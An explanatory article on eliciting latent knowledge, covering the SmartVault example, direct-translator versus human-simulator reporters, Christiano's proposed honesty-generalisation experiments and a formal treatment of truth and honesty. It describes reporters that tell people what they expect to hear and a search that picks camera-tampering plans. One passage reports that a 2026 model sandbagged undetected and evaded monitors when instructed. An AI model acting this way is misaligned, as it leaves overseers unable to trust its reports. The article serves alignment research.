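# Eliciting Latent Knowledge: Can a Reporter Trained on Labelled Cases Be Trusted on New Ones?

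## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out about a situation when the people asking cannot check the answer. Knowledge is "latent" when the system has worked it out and uses it but does not show it in its ordinary output. ELK is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem and described it at length in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation.

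Most people would first try to solve the problem by training a component to answer questions on cases simple enough for people to know the answers, and then using it on cases people cannot judge. Much of the work on ELK is about whether its answers would stay honest on those harder cases.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues introduce the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which houses a diamond. Thieves may try elaborate schemes to steal it, and the building has many sensors and actuators that can stop them if used in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so lets an AI system operate them.

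The core of that system is a predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. A search then tries many sequences and picks the one whose forecast scores highest. To provide the scores, people watch and rate forecast footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings so that the search can score more forecasts than anyone could watch. Many of the sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but this design only requires people to see how the footage ends.

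Different events can produce the same footage. One plan stops the thief. Another lets the thief take the diamond and leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, or feeds the camera a picture of a diamond. People give all these plans the same rating, so the ratings don't steer the search towards the plan that stops the thief. If faking the picture is easier than stopping the thief, the search may well select a plan that fakes it, even if nobody designed the system to deceive.

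Christiano and colleagues favour adding sensors but do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor, and they think it is dangerous and unstable to keep adding cameras to protect against one's own security system. Refusing to build systems that choose plans nobody understands would remove the danger, but they worry that such systems may be very effective, in which case somebody will build them anyway.

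### Why the predictor must in some sense know

The predictor is a neural network, a large mathematical function made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. During training, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. So no programmer writes down what the predictor understands about cameras and thieves. The predictor develops whatever understanding it has because that understanding lowers the loss. This understanding lies in the activations, which have no labels showing which numbers stand for what.

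Now take a plan in which a thief removes the diamond while a device feeds the camera a false picture. Until the device switches on, the footage depends on the room. Afterwards it depends on the device. A predictor that took no account of the device would forecast an empty pedestal, and it would be wrong. If it correctly forecasts a diamond on the screen, and does so reliably across plans of this sort, then the tampering must have entered its computation somewhere. (Reliability matters to the argument. A predictor that forecast a diamond every time would be right about this one clip without having registered anything about the camera.)

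Christiano and colleagues illustrate this claim by supposing that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. The variables could range from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes a joint probability distribution over all the others, and uses it to predict the second part of the video. If it predicts a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, that distribution must include the tampering. Christiano and colleagues do not believe that real networks are this tidy, but they argue that a network could reason this way about some things, and that a method which fails in such a simple case is unlikely to do better in a messy one.

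### Attaching a reporter

If the information is already inside the predictor, it should be possible to ask for it. Christiano and colleagues divide the predictor's work into two stages, first inferring what is happening and then turning that into a video. They attach a second output, or "head", to the first stage and call it the reporter. It shares the predictor's computation up to that point, takes a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and returns an answer instead of a video. An owner who gets the answer "no" can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works or anything else about the predictor's internal state.

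They also write the arrangement as code, using a type of network called a variational autoencoder. A list of numbers, z, represents the state of the world. One part of the network estimates z from the early footage and the actions, a second estimates it again using the later footage as well, and a third turns z back into footage. The loss penalises the network for any gap between the two estimates and for assigning low probability to the real footage. The reporter receives z and a question, but not the video. A person who has seen the footage and the actions sets the reporter's loss, which is zero for a good answer.

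That person has to know the right answer, which restricts the training data. Christiano and colleagues suggest producing the labelled cases by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does and any attempt at tampering is obvious. The plans that matter come later, from a powerful search, and will differ systematically from the labelled ones. Machine-learning researchers call this a distribution shift, and it is a familiar reason for a model to do well in testing and badly in use. ELK has a further difficulty, which is that two different reporters could fit the labelled cases perfectly. A direct translator puts the predictor's model of the situation into human terms, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. When ARC announced the work, it said the core difficulty was learning how to map between an AI's model of the world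 and a human's, since the two may not share concepts.

Experiments on real networks mostly use probes, which are much smaller than a full question-answering head. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input and predicts a label such as true or false. The usual linear probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the large network. A probe can answer only the one question it learned, but it takes little compute to train and reads the network's internal state directly.

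Researchers often score such classifiers by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a tampering detector gives three tampered clips the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean clips 0.5 and 0.2. The tampered clip scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a tampered and a clean clip, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector can tell the two kinds of clip apart but tends to score the clean ones higher. Computing AUROC requires correct labels, so to test a reporter on "uncheckable" cases, an experimenter has to use cases with known answers and keep those answers out of the training data.

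### Why not simply ask?

Language models answer questions in words, and many current ones first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. EleutherAI's introduction *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that asking a model may fail because it first learns to continue human text, and people often write false things, so the likeliest continuation is not always true. Reading the chain of thought helps only while it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In adversarial tests it deliberately underperformed without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. These findings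 come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do when instructed and are weaker than evidence that it hides things unprompted. In OpenAI's wider evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. The design of future models may add to that need. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared Astra's architecture would set a precedent and eventually lead to models whose reasoning steps people cannot read at all.

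### A current case: proofs that few people can check

Research mathematics now provides real examples of answers that people struggle to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, most of them the work of an unreleased model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. People have to check the rest, which is hard. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could make no sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI had warned that some of the results without a Lean version might contain errors, and within a day it withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction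 Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the construction that the other two relied on.

A machine-checked proof does not always verify the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge of an earlier OpenAI result, which concerned the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. The team found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does capture a solution, so the result probably stands, but a reader who assumed that the Lean proof verified the paper would have been mistaken.

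This case resembles the SmartVault only if the model's internal computation represented the hole in the proof and the manuscript left it out. If the model missed the sign error, no method of elicitation could have revealed it. We can't tell from the withdrawals which of these happened. We could train a reporter on the proofs that Lean has checked and ask it whether the unchecked ones are sound, but we would still need to know whether proofs that nobody has formalised are similar enough to the checked ones for its answers to be trusted.

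### The formal statement

The formal version starts from an ordinary model and asks for one that does the same job and also answers questions. Let M be the model's architecture and L its training loss, with some optimisation procedure to find weights that make L small. Christiano and colleagues call this starting point the unaligned benchmark. A solution supplies a modified architecture, M⁺, which produces the same outputs as M and can then answer a question Q in natural language. It also supplies a way of training M⁺ that takes a similar amount of computation. The trained M⁺ has to meet three conditions:

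1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss L is about as low as the benchmark's.
3. When somebody asks a question Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer A′.

The limits on running time, loss and training computation ensure that a solution is competitive. If getting an honest reporter meant using a much weaker predictor, the vault would guard the diamond less well, and its owner would be tempted to do without the reporter.

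Condition 3 matters most. A reporter fails it only if it gives a bad answer when a better one is available inside the predictor. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the owner, a reporter that says the diamond is safe has not failed, even though its answer is false, because nothing in the predictor contradicts it.

### What counts as knowing

The problem depends on what it means for a model to "know" something, which Christiano and colleagues do not formally define. They list features that together make a strong case that a model gave answer A while knowing that A′ was better.

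Part of the list concerns the question, which should be about something definite in the outside world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and should have the same plain meaning here as in the training examples. A and A′ should be very different answers. The fact should have observable effects that people roughly understand, even if things they do not understand also affect the observations. The model should fully understand how people use the relevant words, enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, and should answer correctly whenever people could have worked out the truth themselves. This last requirement rules out a misunderstanding of the question as the explanation for a wrong answer.

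The remaining conditions concern the computation. The fact must matter to the task, so that the best forecast would change if the fact did. Some feature of the network's computation must correlate robustly with the fact, and that correlation must help cause the low loss. Finally, in the case at hand, that same feature must make the model's output fit the real world, where A′ is right, much better than it would fit a world in which A was the better answer. In the SmartVault, the feature would be some pattern in the activations that tracks tampering and without which the forecast footage would be wrong.

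Christiano and colleagues do not claim that all of these conditions are necessary for knowledge, and they admit that they cannot test for them in an arbitrary model. The conditions on the computation are demanding for a real network, since someone would have to find the feature and then show that the model's computation depends on it. They therefore leave it to human judgement whether a model knows something. This would be a serious weakness if their arguments depended on borderline cases, but they reply that the existing proposals so far fail in examples where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew better. By the time a proposal fails only in debatable cases, they argue, the field will have made a lot of progress.

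### Narrow elicitation

The problem is limited further to "narrow elicitation", in which the reporter has to answer questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who could see what was happening. It does not have to explain new concepts, settle borderline cases, or report events that people have no way of asking about.

Researchers want the reporter to distinguish the expected history behind an observation from other histories that would look the same. Suppose a chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair that stood there at 7:05. If nothing has happened to it, the reporter should say that it is the same chair, even if the predictor describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no concept of a chair. If someone replaced the chair with a carefully matched copy, it would be plainly wrong for the reporter to say that the chair looks the same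 because nothing happened, whatever technology made the swap possible. The reporter need not describe the swap. It could even answer that the resemblance came about by chance, as long as it did not say that nothing had happened.

Another example shows what a narrow reporter may and may not leave out. Someone asks Bob for a random number and he says "7", because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. A narrow reporter may say the choice was random, since people expect no further explanation. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts, and makes him say that Paris is the capital of France, then the answer "because he learned it in school" is false in a way that people can understand.

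Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that even this modest ability could make powerful AI safe, because they see a good future as a little like a safe diamond. If AI systems keep people alive and well and leave them room to become wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. In their sketch, a person uses the reporter only to judge the next 24 hours and to choose which possible future self to hand decisions to. That self chooses the next one, and so on through a long chain. They acknowledge that the sketch has gaps. One gap is that narrow elicitation would not flag manipulation too subtle for its victim to recognise, such as an advertisement that changes someone's values years later. Their idea for dealing with such manipulation by other means is tentative.

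### Why the worst case?

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works no matter how training shapes the model. They look for one through a game between a "builder", who proposes a method, and a "breaker", who describes a possible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder may reply that the situation is inconsistent or that training would still find the honest reporter. If the reply fails, the method fails too, however unlikely the situation is.

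This standard is severe, and they give two reasons for it. The first is that a method that depends on people being able to outwit the AI could stop working soon after systems pass human ability in the areas that matter, with little warning and little time to find another. The second is that researchers can work through simple imagined cases on paper faster than they can run experiments, and can use these cases to study problems that the models of 2021 were too weak to show.

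This standard is limited because a counterexample shows only that a method can fail, not how often it would fail on the networks that people actually train. Christiano and colleagues were also unsure that their goal was reachable, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50 per cent. They write that some more optimistic people expect to get by with weaker AI systems, whose work people can break into pieces they understand, and to have those systems help with the rest. Others expect ELK to be easy, perhaps because a reporter trained on questions that people can answer confidently will also answer harder ones honestly.

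## Why might a reporter trained on checked cases be honest on unchecked ones?

In 2021, before the ELK report came out, Christiano described the simplest version of this hope in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A developer trains an AI system to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the developer's account. To train the system to answer questions, people choose ones they can answer reliably and train it on their answers. Christiano calls this the naive training strategy and says the idea isn't new.

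If the system buys a stock because it expects a merger, he wants it to mention the merger. If it expects the merger because executives have been in talks for a month, he wants to hear about the talks too. His questions are about the world, not the reasons for the system's decisions, and he wants any knowledge that helps the system do its job to help it answer them as well. The question-answering part of the system is therefore a reporter, and the rest acts as the predictor.

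### Why honesty might be the easiest thing to learn

The predictor already represents what is happening in the vault before the reporter's training starts, so an honest reporter only has to translate that representation into human language. If a simple translation exists, it works on both labelled and unlabelled cases. It also scores well on the labels, so gradient descent could find it.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarised the argument in his Alignment Newsletter (2021). He wrote that answering as well as you can feels like a much simpler way to get answers right than predicting what a person would say. He used "optimism about generalization" to mean the expectation that a model will therefore stay honest on complex or misleading cases, and he thought this view was common among machine-learning researchers. Christiano had the same impression after seven years of conversations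 with them. Many of those who were optimistic about alignment expected to find some way of getting sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly, but many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. Christiano disagreed with the sceptics mainly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

### Reusing a model of people

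Christiano calls honest answering the "intended policy", and a reporter that follows it is a direct translator. He calls the alternative the "instrumental policy", which is to give whatever answers get a low loss. When the loss measures agreement with people's answers, this means predicting what people would say, so the reporter is a human simulator. A different loss function would not remove the problem, because a reporter could still get a low loss with bad answers wherever people can't tell them from good ones.

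The instrumental policy is closely related to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. But the instrumental policy doesn't require such a plan. Christiano often has in mind a model that games the loss for its own sake, not to gain influence.

He expects such a policy because much of the machinery for it may already exist. Suppose the SmartVault's camera records guards talking. To predict the footage, the predictor has to predict what a guard will say on seeing the pedestal, so it learns some machinery for turning what a person sees into what that person says. A human simulator can pass the footage and the question to this machinery and output the result. A direct translator may need new machinery to translate the predictor's own representation of the room into English. The finished model would then contain two implementations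 of language, one for predicting speakers and one for stating what the predictor has worked out. If gradient descent favours the policy that needs the least new machinery, it may favour the simulator, even though honesty sounds simpler when described in words.

The strength of this argument depends on the predictor. If the predictor's task never involves people, a human simulator has to build a model of them from scratch and loses its advantage. If the predictor represents the vault in terms very unlike diamonds and thieves, translation is harder and the simulator's advantage grows. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they certainly have machinery for predicting people. They may also have learned many human concepts from that text, which would make translation easier. We can't tell from the argument which effect is larger.

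Errors in the labels could also favour the simulator. Christiano tried to design a training method that avoided both problems. He did not think he had succeeded, but he was reasonably optimistic that some approach could.

### Not understanding and not reporting

A reporter can be wrong about a new case because the predictor models the case incorrectly, or because the predictor models it correctly but the reporter doesn't report it accurately. In a second post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano describes the first as a failure of capability generalisation and the second as a failure of motive generalisation.

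Suppose a thief fills the vault with smoke, which never appeared in training. If the predictor's forecasts become useless, that is a failure of capability. But suppose the forecasts stay accurate in a way that depends on the diamond being gone, and the reporter still says the diamond is safe. Then honest reporting has failed to carry over to the new case even though the predictor's abilities did.

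For ELK, optimism about generalisation concerns only the second kind of failure. It is the hope that when the predictor copes with a new case, the reporter will too. This is narrower than hoping that neural networks will work on unfamiliar inputs in general. The distinction also affects how to interpret a bad result. Christiano proposed testing models in areas where their abilities already generalise, so that lack of ability would not be the obvious explanation for a failure. He said he would be rather sceptical of anyone who accepted that current models fail such tests but expected future ones to pass just because they are smarter.

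### The translation experiment

Christiano's proposed test uses a language model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text but has not seen a large set of translations. The experimenters want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They divide the questions into those about grammar, those about what words and phrases literally mean, and those about tone, such as whether the speaker seems angry or sad. They pretend that they can look up grammar in a textbook and definitions in a dictionary but have no way to judge tone.

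| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses it to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The model answers questions about it accurately | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick means that training has selected for that behaviour. The ticks in the top row come from learning to predict text, since a model that ignored tone would be worse at guessing the next word. The first two in the bottom row come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, here the questions people can check. The experiment tests whether training that fills the other five cells also produces the behaviour in the sixth, without direct training on it. Christiano took this picture from a talk by John Schulman, who suggested that generalisation may be more likely when it fills in a missing cell of such a grid.

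Bilingual speakers can judge tone, so the experimenters can check the answers afterwards. Christiano suggests taking one category and comparing a model that had labels for it with a model that didn't. Comparing scores for tone with scores for grammar could mislead, because one may be harder than the other. If the model with grammar labels got 90 per cent of grammar questions right and the model without them got 60, the 30-point gap would be the accuracy lost by relying on labels from the other categories.

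The columns could also be languages, with labels for German and Spanish and a test on French. Or they could be levels of difficulty, with labels for sentences that schoolchildren can read and a test on sentences written for college students. If these versions gave different results, Christiano thought it would be worth finding out why.

One commenter pointed out that a tick is a matter of degree. GPT-3 probably has an imperfect grasp of tone, so training on tone labels would improve that grasp as well as teach the model to report what it had already learned. The commenter imagined a model that gave coherent but wrong answers 10 per cent of the time with such labels and 17 per cent without them, and asked what to conclude. Christiano said he would tentatively call that a negative result, but he agreed that a convincing answer would take careful work, including a look at how the gap changes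 as models grow. This is a serious problem for the design, because the gap mixes the two kinds of failure that the experiment is supposed to separate.

### Why three to five categories?

Machine-learning systems usually generalise better when they train on many varied examples. A model trained on labels for a thousand categories of question might well handle one more. Christiano was more interested in having three to five categories because he thought the real problem would look like that. In his sketch, people can answer some questions quickly and others after careful thought. Careful people make mistakes on a third group, but a very thorough analysis can catch them. People never get the right answer on the last group.

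That makes four columns, and only the last lacks accurate labels. Collecting a million more questions that people can answer quickly would add a lot of data to the first column but no new column. A reporter would still have to make a few large jumps to new kinds of question, and nobody can check its answers after the last jump. Variety within a column may still help. One could test whether training on a wider range of questions about easy sentences improves the reporter's answers about hard ones.

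Christiano acknowledged that the split between grammar, definitions and tone may not resemble the split between questions people can and can't answer. He was not very worried about this, because experiments with several kinds of split could show what generalisation depends on. Researchers could then ask whether the questions nobody can answer differ from the others in any of those respects.

### Training for plausible answers

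Christiano guessed that labels for two categories would not be enough to get honest answers in a third. He thought success much more likely if people also trained the model to give plausible answers in the third category. For example, someone who reads no French can still reject some answers about tone. If asked whether the author is angry or sad, a model that replies that "en colère" means "angry" has answered a different question. A reply that the word "fin" suggests sadness is at least the right kind of answer, even if the reader can't tell whether it is true.

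This adds a row to the grid for plausible answers, with a tick in every column, including tone. The experimenters could add stricter checks, such as comparing the claimed tone with the literal meaning of the sentence or asking about the same construction in several contexts. A model that passes must either be telling the truth about tone or be very good at making things up. Since it already has to tell the truth about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about everything may be the easiest thing for it to learn.

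Even with such training, Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50 per cent. He also had reason to discount a success, because honesty could be easier to learn for French than for subjects no human understands. The text that a language model learns from probably contains something close to honest answers about French, and far fewer convincing false ones, but it contains nothing on those other subjects. He suggested a follow-up with a model that plays Go or the video game StarCraft and answers questions about the game, ideally without having read anything about it.

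Christiano did not expect the instrumental policy to appear in systems like GPT-3, so if they generalised badly, the cause would probably be a more ordinary problem that researchers could study straight away. If they generalised well, the instrumental policy would become his main reason for pessimism. Anthropic has since studied whether developers can make models more honest.

### A critic's objections

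In the discussion under the post, one critic very roughly estimated the chance of a negative result at over 80 per cent. The critic described the optimists as hoping that models could learn from feedback on easy decisions and then make important ones that nobody can check. Christiano replied that this was less plausible for decisions than for some kinds of report. Unlike decisions, honest translation from a model's picture of the world into a person's has an intended behaviour that is the same in every case, which a model could pick up.

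The critic accepted that honesty might generalise somewhat better in translation but thought it unlikely to generalise completely. Christiano was unsure about that and pointed out that the experiment could test it. He needs complete generalisation because he wants a method that keeps working however capable AI systems become and gives answers that reflect everything the system knows.

His point about uniformity explains why honest reporting could be learned from a few categories, but it doesn't show that training would produce it, because "say what a person would say" is an equally uniform rule.

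The critic also expected such training to make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more accurate, which would make the remaining errors harder to spot. Christiano replied that strict enough checks rule out nearly all the ways of answering badly. He pictured only a few separate policies surviving, one of them honest, and the remaining question was which one training would reach. The critic instead pictured a continuous range of policies, from completely honest ones to ones whose answers are coherent but often wrong. Christiano answered that a model can't stay coherent under questioning unless it understands a good deal about what people mean by their words. That is a reason to expect the model to understand the questions, but a human simulator would understand them too.

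### Generalisation or better supervision?

The critic was much more hopeful about scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone. An AI system might summarise the arguments on both sides of a hard question, or break it into smaller questions that people can answer. On this view, people may eventually be able to get all or nearly all questions right with such help. Scalable oversight is meant to supply the missing labels in the grid, whereas optimists about generalisation expect good answers without them. A negative result from the translation experiment would therefore count against optimism about generalisation but not against scalable oversight, and Christiano agreed with the critic about this.

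Christiano usually had scalable oversight in mind, but he thought it would be inadequate in some cases. He suggested that a realistic approach would rely on generalisation where there was reason to expect it to work, and use the resulting facts to help supervise. For example, people could use a reporter's answers about what is happening in the vault right now when they judge a more complicated plan, though their judgement would be only as reliable as those answers.

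## Why do correct labels not settle which reporter is learned?

A direct translator and a human simulator can give the same answer to every question in the training data. If they do, they have the same training loss, so the labels do not determine which one gradient descent finds. Christiano and colleagues study this problem in a test case where the predictor uses a Bayes net for inference and the people who label its cases use a different one.

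### Two models of the same vault

If an arrow in a Bayes net runs from one variable to another, the first is a "parent" of the second. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values, and multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

A net is easy to run forwards, starting with the variables that have no parents and working down. Working backwards from an observation to its causes can be very hard because many combinations of causes may explain the observation, so large nets need some method of approximation.

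Suppose a person's net has only three variables. The diamond is in the room with probability 0.9. Independently, something has fooled the camera with probability 0.001. The screen shows a diamond if either is true and an empty pedestal otherwise. The person sees a diamond on the screen. The chance of seeing one was 1 − 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.9001, so the probability that the diamond is there is 0.9 / 0.9001, or about 99.99 per cent. That is a reasonable conclusion for someone who knows nothing more.

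The predictor's net is far larger. Given a plan in which a device takes over the camera while a thief leaves with the diamond, it infers both events and still predicts that the screen will show a diamond. The two nets therefore predict the same footage but differ on what happened in the room.

### Two ways to answer

A direct translator works out the person's variables from the predictor's. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the person has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator finds the point where the diamond is, checks which of the person's descriptions fits that point, and uses that description to answer the question. For the plan with the device, it reports that the diamond is in the robber's pack.

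A human simulator takes from the predictor only what a person could have seen: the early footage, the actions and the forecast of the later footage. It then runs the person's inference on them. For the same plan, it arrives at 99.99 per cent and reports that the diamond is safe. It has access to the rest of the predictor's state but doesn't use it, so it would give the same wrong answer however simple the question was and however well the predictor understood the plan.

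Translation is straightforward in this example, but Christiano and colleagues say they don't know how to specify it in general, or even how to explain why a correct translation should exist. Their intuition is that both nets make good predictions because each corresponds in some way to reality. A translator could then go from the predictor's net to reality and from reality to the person's net.

They also give an example that is precise enough to write as code. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change by fixed rules. The predictor assigns a probability P(h) to each possible history h of the grid. People can't see individual cells. They see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain changes in these counts by objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. Someone asks how likely it is that a certain object is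 at a certain place and time:

- The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object, and adds up P(h) over the histories in which that pattern is there.
- The human simulator works out the counts that each history would produce and the probability that a person would give after seeing them. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each by P(h).

The two answers agree when the counts clearly identify the right object. They differ when another arrangement of cells produces the same counts, because the simulator can't distinguish the arrangements.

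### A thousand labelled cases

Suppose the vault's owner has 1,000 labelled cases. In 700 the diamond stays on the pedestal, in 200 a thief takes it in plain view, and in 100 a weak AI covers the lens with a photograph, clumsily enough that anyone would notice. Both reporters answer all 1,000 correctly. Setting some of these cases aside as a test wouldn't tell the reporters apart, since both would get those right too.

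A powerful search now produces 1,000 new plans for dealing with a skilled thief. Forty of them stop him, and 940 fail in ways that anyone can see. The other 20 let him take the diamond and feed the camera a perfect picture of it. If the predictor models every plan correctly, the direct translator answers correctly for all 1,000 plans and the human simulator for 980, an accuracy of 98 per cent.

But the owner runs only plans that the reporter calls safe. The simulator calls 60 plans safe, and in 20 of those the diamond is gone, so an owner who picked one at random would lose the diamond one time in three. If the thief is so skilled that no plan stops him, the only plans the simulator calls safe are those 20, and the search will always pick one of them. The direct translator would report that none of the plans is safe. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a reporter used to choose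 plans, because the search can find the rare cases where the reporter is wrong.

Labels never rule out every bad reporter. For example, a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana" would fit any correct labels collected in 2021. Christiano and colleagues ignore such reporters because they expect a realistic regulariser to exclude them. A regulariser is a penalty that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it follows the procedure that produced the labels, in which a person looked at the footage and drew a conclusion.

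Even with this tie, training might not produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. That uncertainty is enough for them to reject the method, because they want one that works in the worst case.

### When some labels are wrong

The tie also depends on perfect labels. Suppose that in ten of the 1,000 training cases the thief has taken the diamond, but people mistake a reflection for it and label the case "safe". The simulator makes the same mistake, because it runs the same inference on the same footage, so it still agrees with every label. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone in those ten cases, so it agrees with only 99 per cent of the labels, and this difference favours the simulator in training.

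The gap in loss can be larger than the one-percentage-point gap in agreement with the labels. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to the label. If both reporters give their answers a probability of 99 per cent, the direct translator's average loss is about 0.056 and the simulator's is about 0.010.

The simulator gains only from labelling mistakes that follow a pattern. If a tired rater presses the wrong button at random in ten cases, neither reporter can predict which ones, so the mistakes penalize both equally on average.

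Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an earlier discussion by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a similar problem. One person puts objects in front of an AI system's webcam, and another looks at the scene and labels it. The designer wants the system to learn what a strawberry is, but the most accurate way to predict the labels will always involve predicting the labeller. According to Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky was tentatively optimistic about handling this problem in the machine learning of the time but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful AI.

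Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to cope with errors:

- The loss could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. A reporter would then gain nothing by copying people's arbitrary choices between acceptable answers.
- A second AI system could point out ways in which a label might be wrong, and people could leave out any case that they then doubted. This assumes that somebody can train the critic to do so reliably, though they think the task would be fairly easy for a system that can predict both the truth and people's judgements.
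- An algorithm could look for the few cases with an unusually large effect on the reporter, so that people could check them again or discard them.

The more labels the reporter needs, the more accurate they have to be. If it needs 10,000, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be enough. Producing a billion labels without a mistake would require an error rate of around one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think that rate might be achievable with realistic care.

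"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats label errors as the smaller problem. Removing every error would only make the direct translator fit the labels as well as the human simulator does, not better. A training method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate a few mistakes.

### Truth and honesty in a formal model

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument about the two reporters into theorems. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables are an agent's choices, and utility variables are what training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent can observe that variable before choosing. The agent can be a system that only answers questions, so it can represent a predictor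 with its reporter attached.

Their main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but nobody has measured sunshine. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements, and the system may be able to infer sunshine from them. There is no arrow from sunshine to utility, because the developers can't reward an answer by comparing it with something they didn't observe.

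In these diagrams, a distribution shift is a change in the probabilities of one or more variables, such as when the reports start to come from a hotter country. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives a policy, or way of choosing answers, for every possible shift. The agent is "robustly capable" if each of these policies earns the highest expected utility. Suppose an agent's reward depends on the real wind, and it learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero. If the agent is robustly capable, it stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from other evidence.

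The formal model keeps the true structure of the world separate from the agent's own model of it. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes),

where both probabilities come from the agent's own model. The honest answer is thus the agent's best guess. This is a limited kind of honesty, since an agent that is 51 per cent sure the diamond is safe can answer "safe" and leave out the other 49. Friedl and colleagues chose it because it is conceptually simpler, and because language models usually assert facts instead of giving probabilities.

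A football referee can be honest without being truthful. If he relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, he will honestly make some wrong calls because he lacks the information to do better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they were bribed, so he overrules a correct call. He is honest too, but his mistake comes from a wrong model of the world.

Theorem 4.1 describes a situation where neither problem arises. Suppose anyone with a correct model could determine the value of Y with certainty from the agent's observations. Then, in suitable environments, the best guess of an agent above some level of capability is always right, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

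The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent must have an accurate model of the world if it adapts nearly perfectly to a wide range of shifts. Suppose the agent's regret, the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy, is at most δ. Each conditional probability in its model then differs from the true one by at most a constant times δ. These errors build up when the agent combines the probabilities to infer Y, but for any fixed net the total error is at most a larger constant K times δ. A correct model gives the true value of Y a probability of 1, so the agent gives it at least 1 − Kδ. If Kδ is below one half, the true value is the agent's best guess.

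One reason for optimism is that developers can reward honesty by rewarding true answers when they can check the truth. But they also want the agent to stay honest when they can't check, and then it may receive no reward for honesty.

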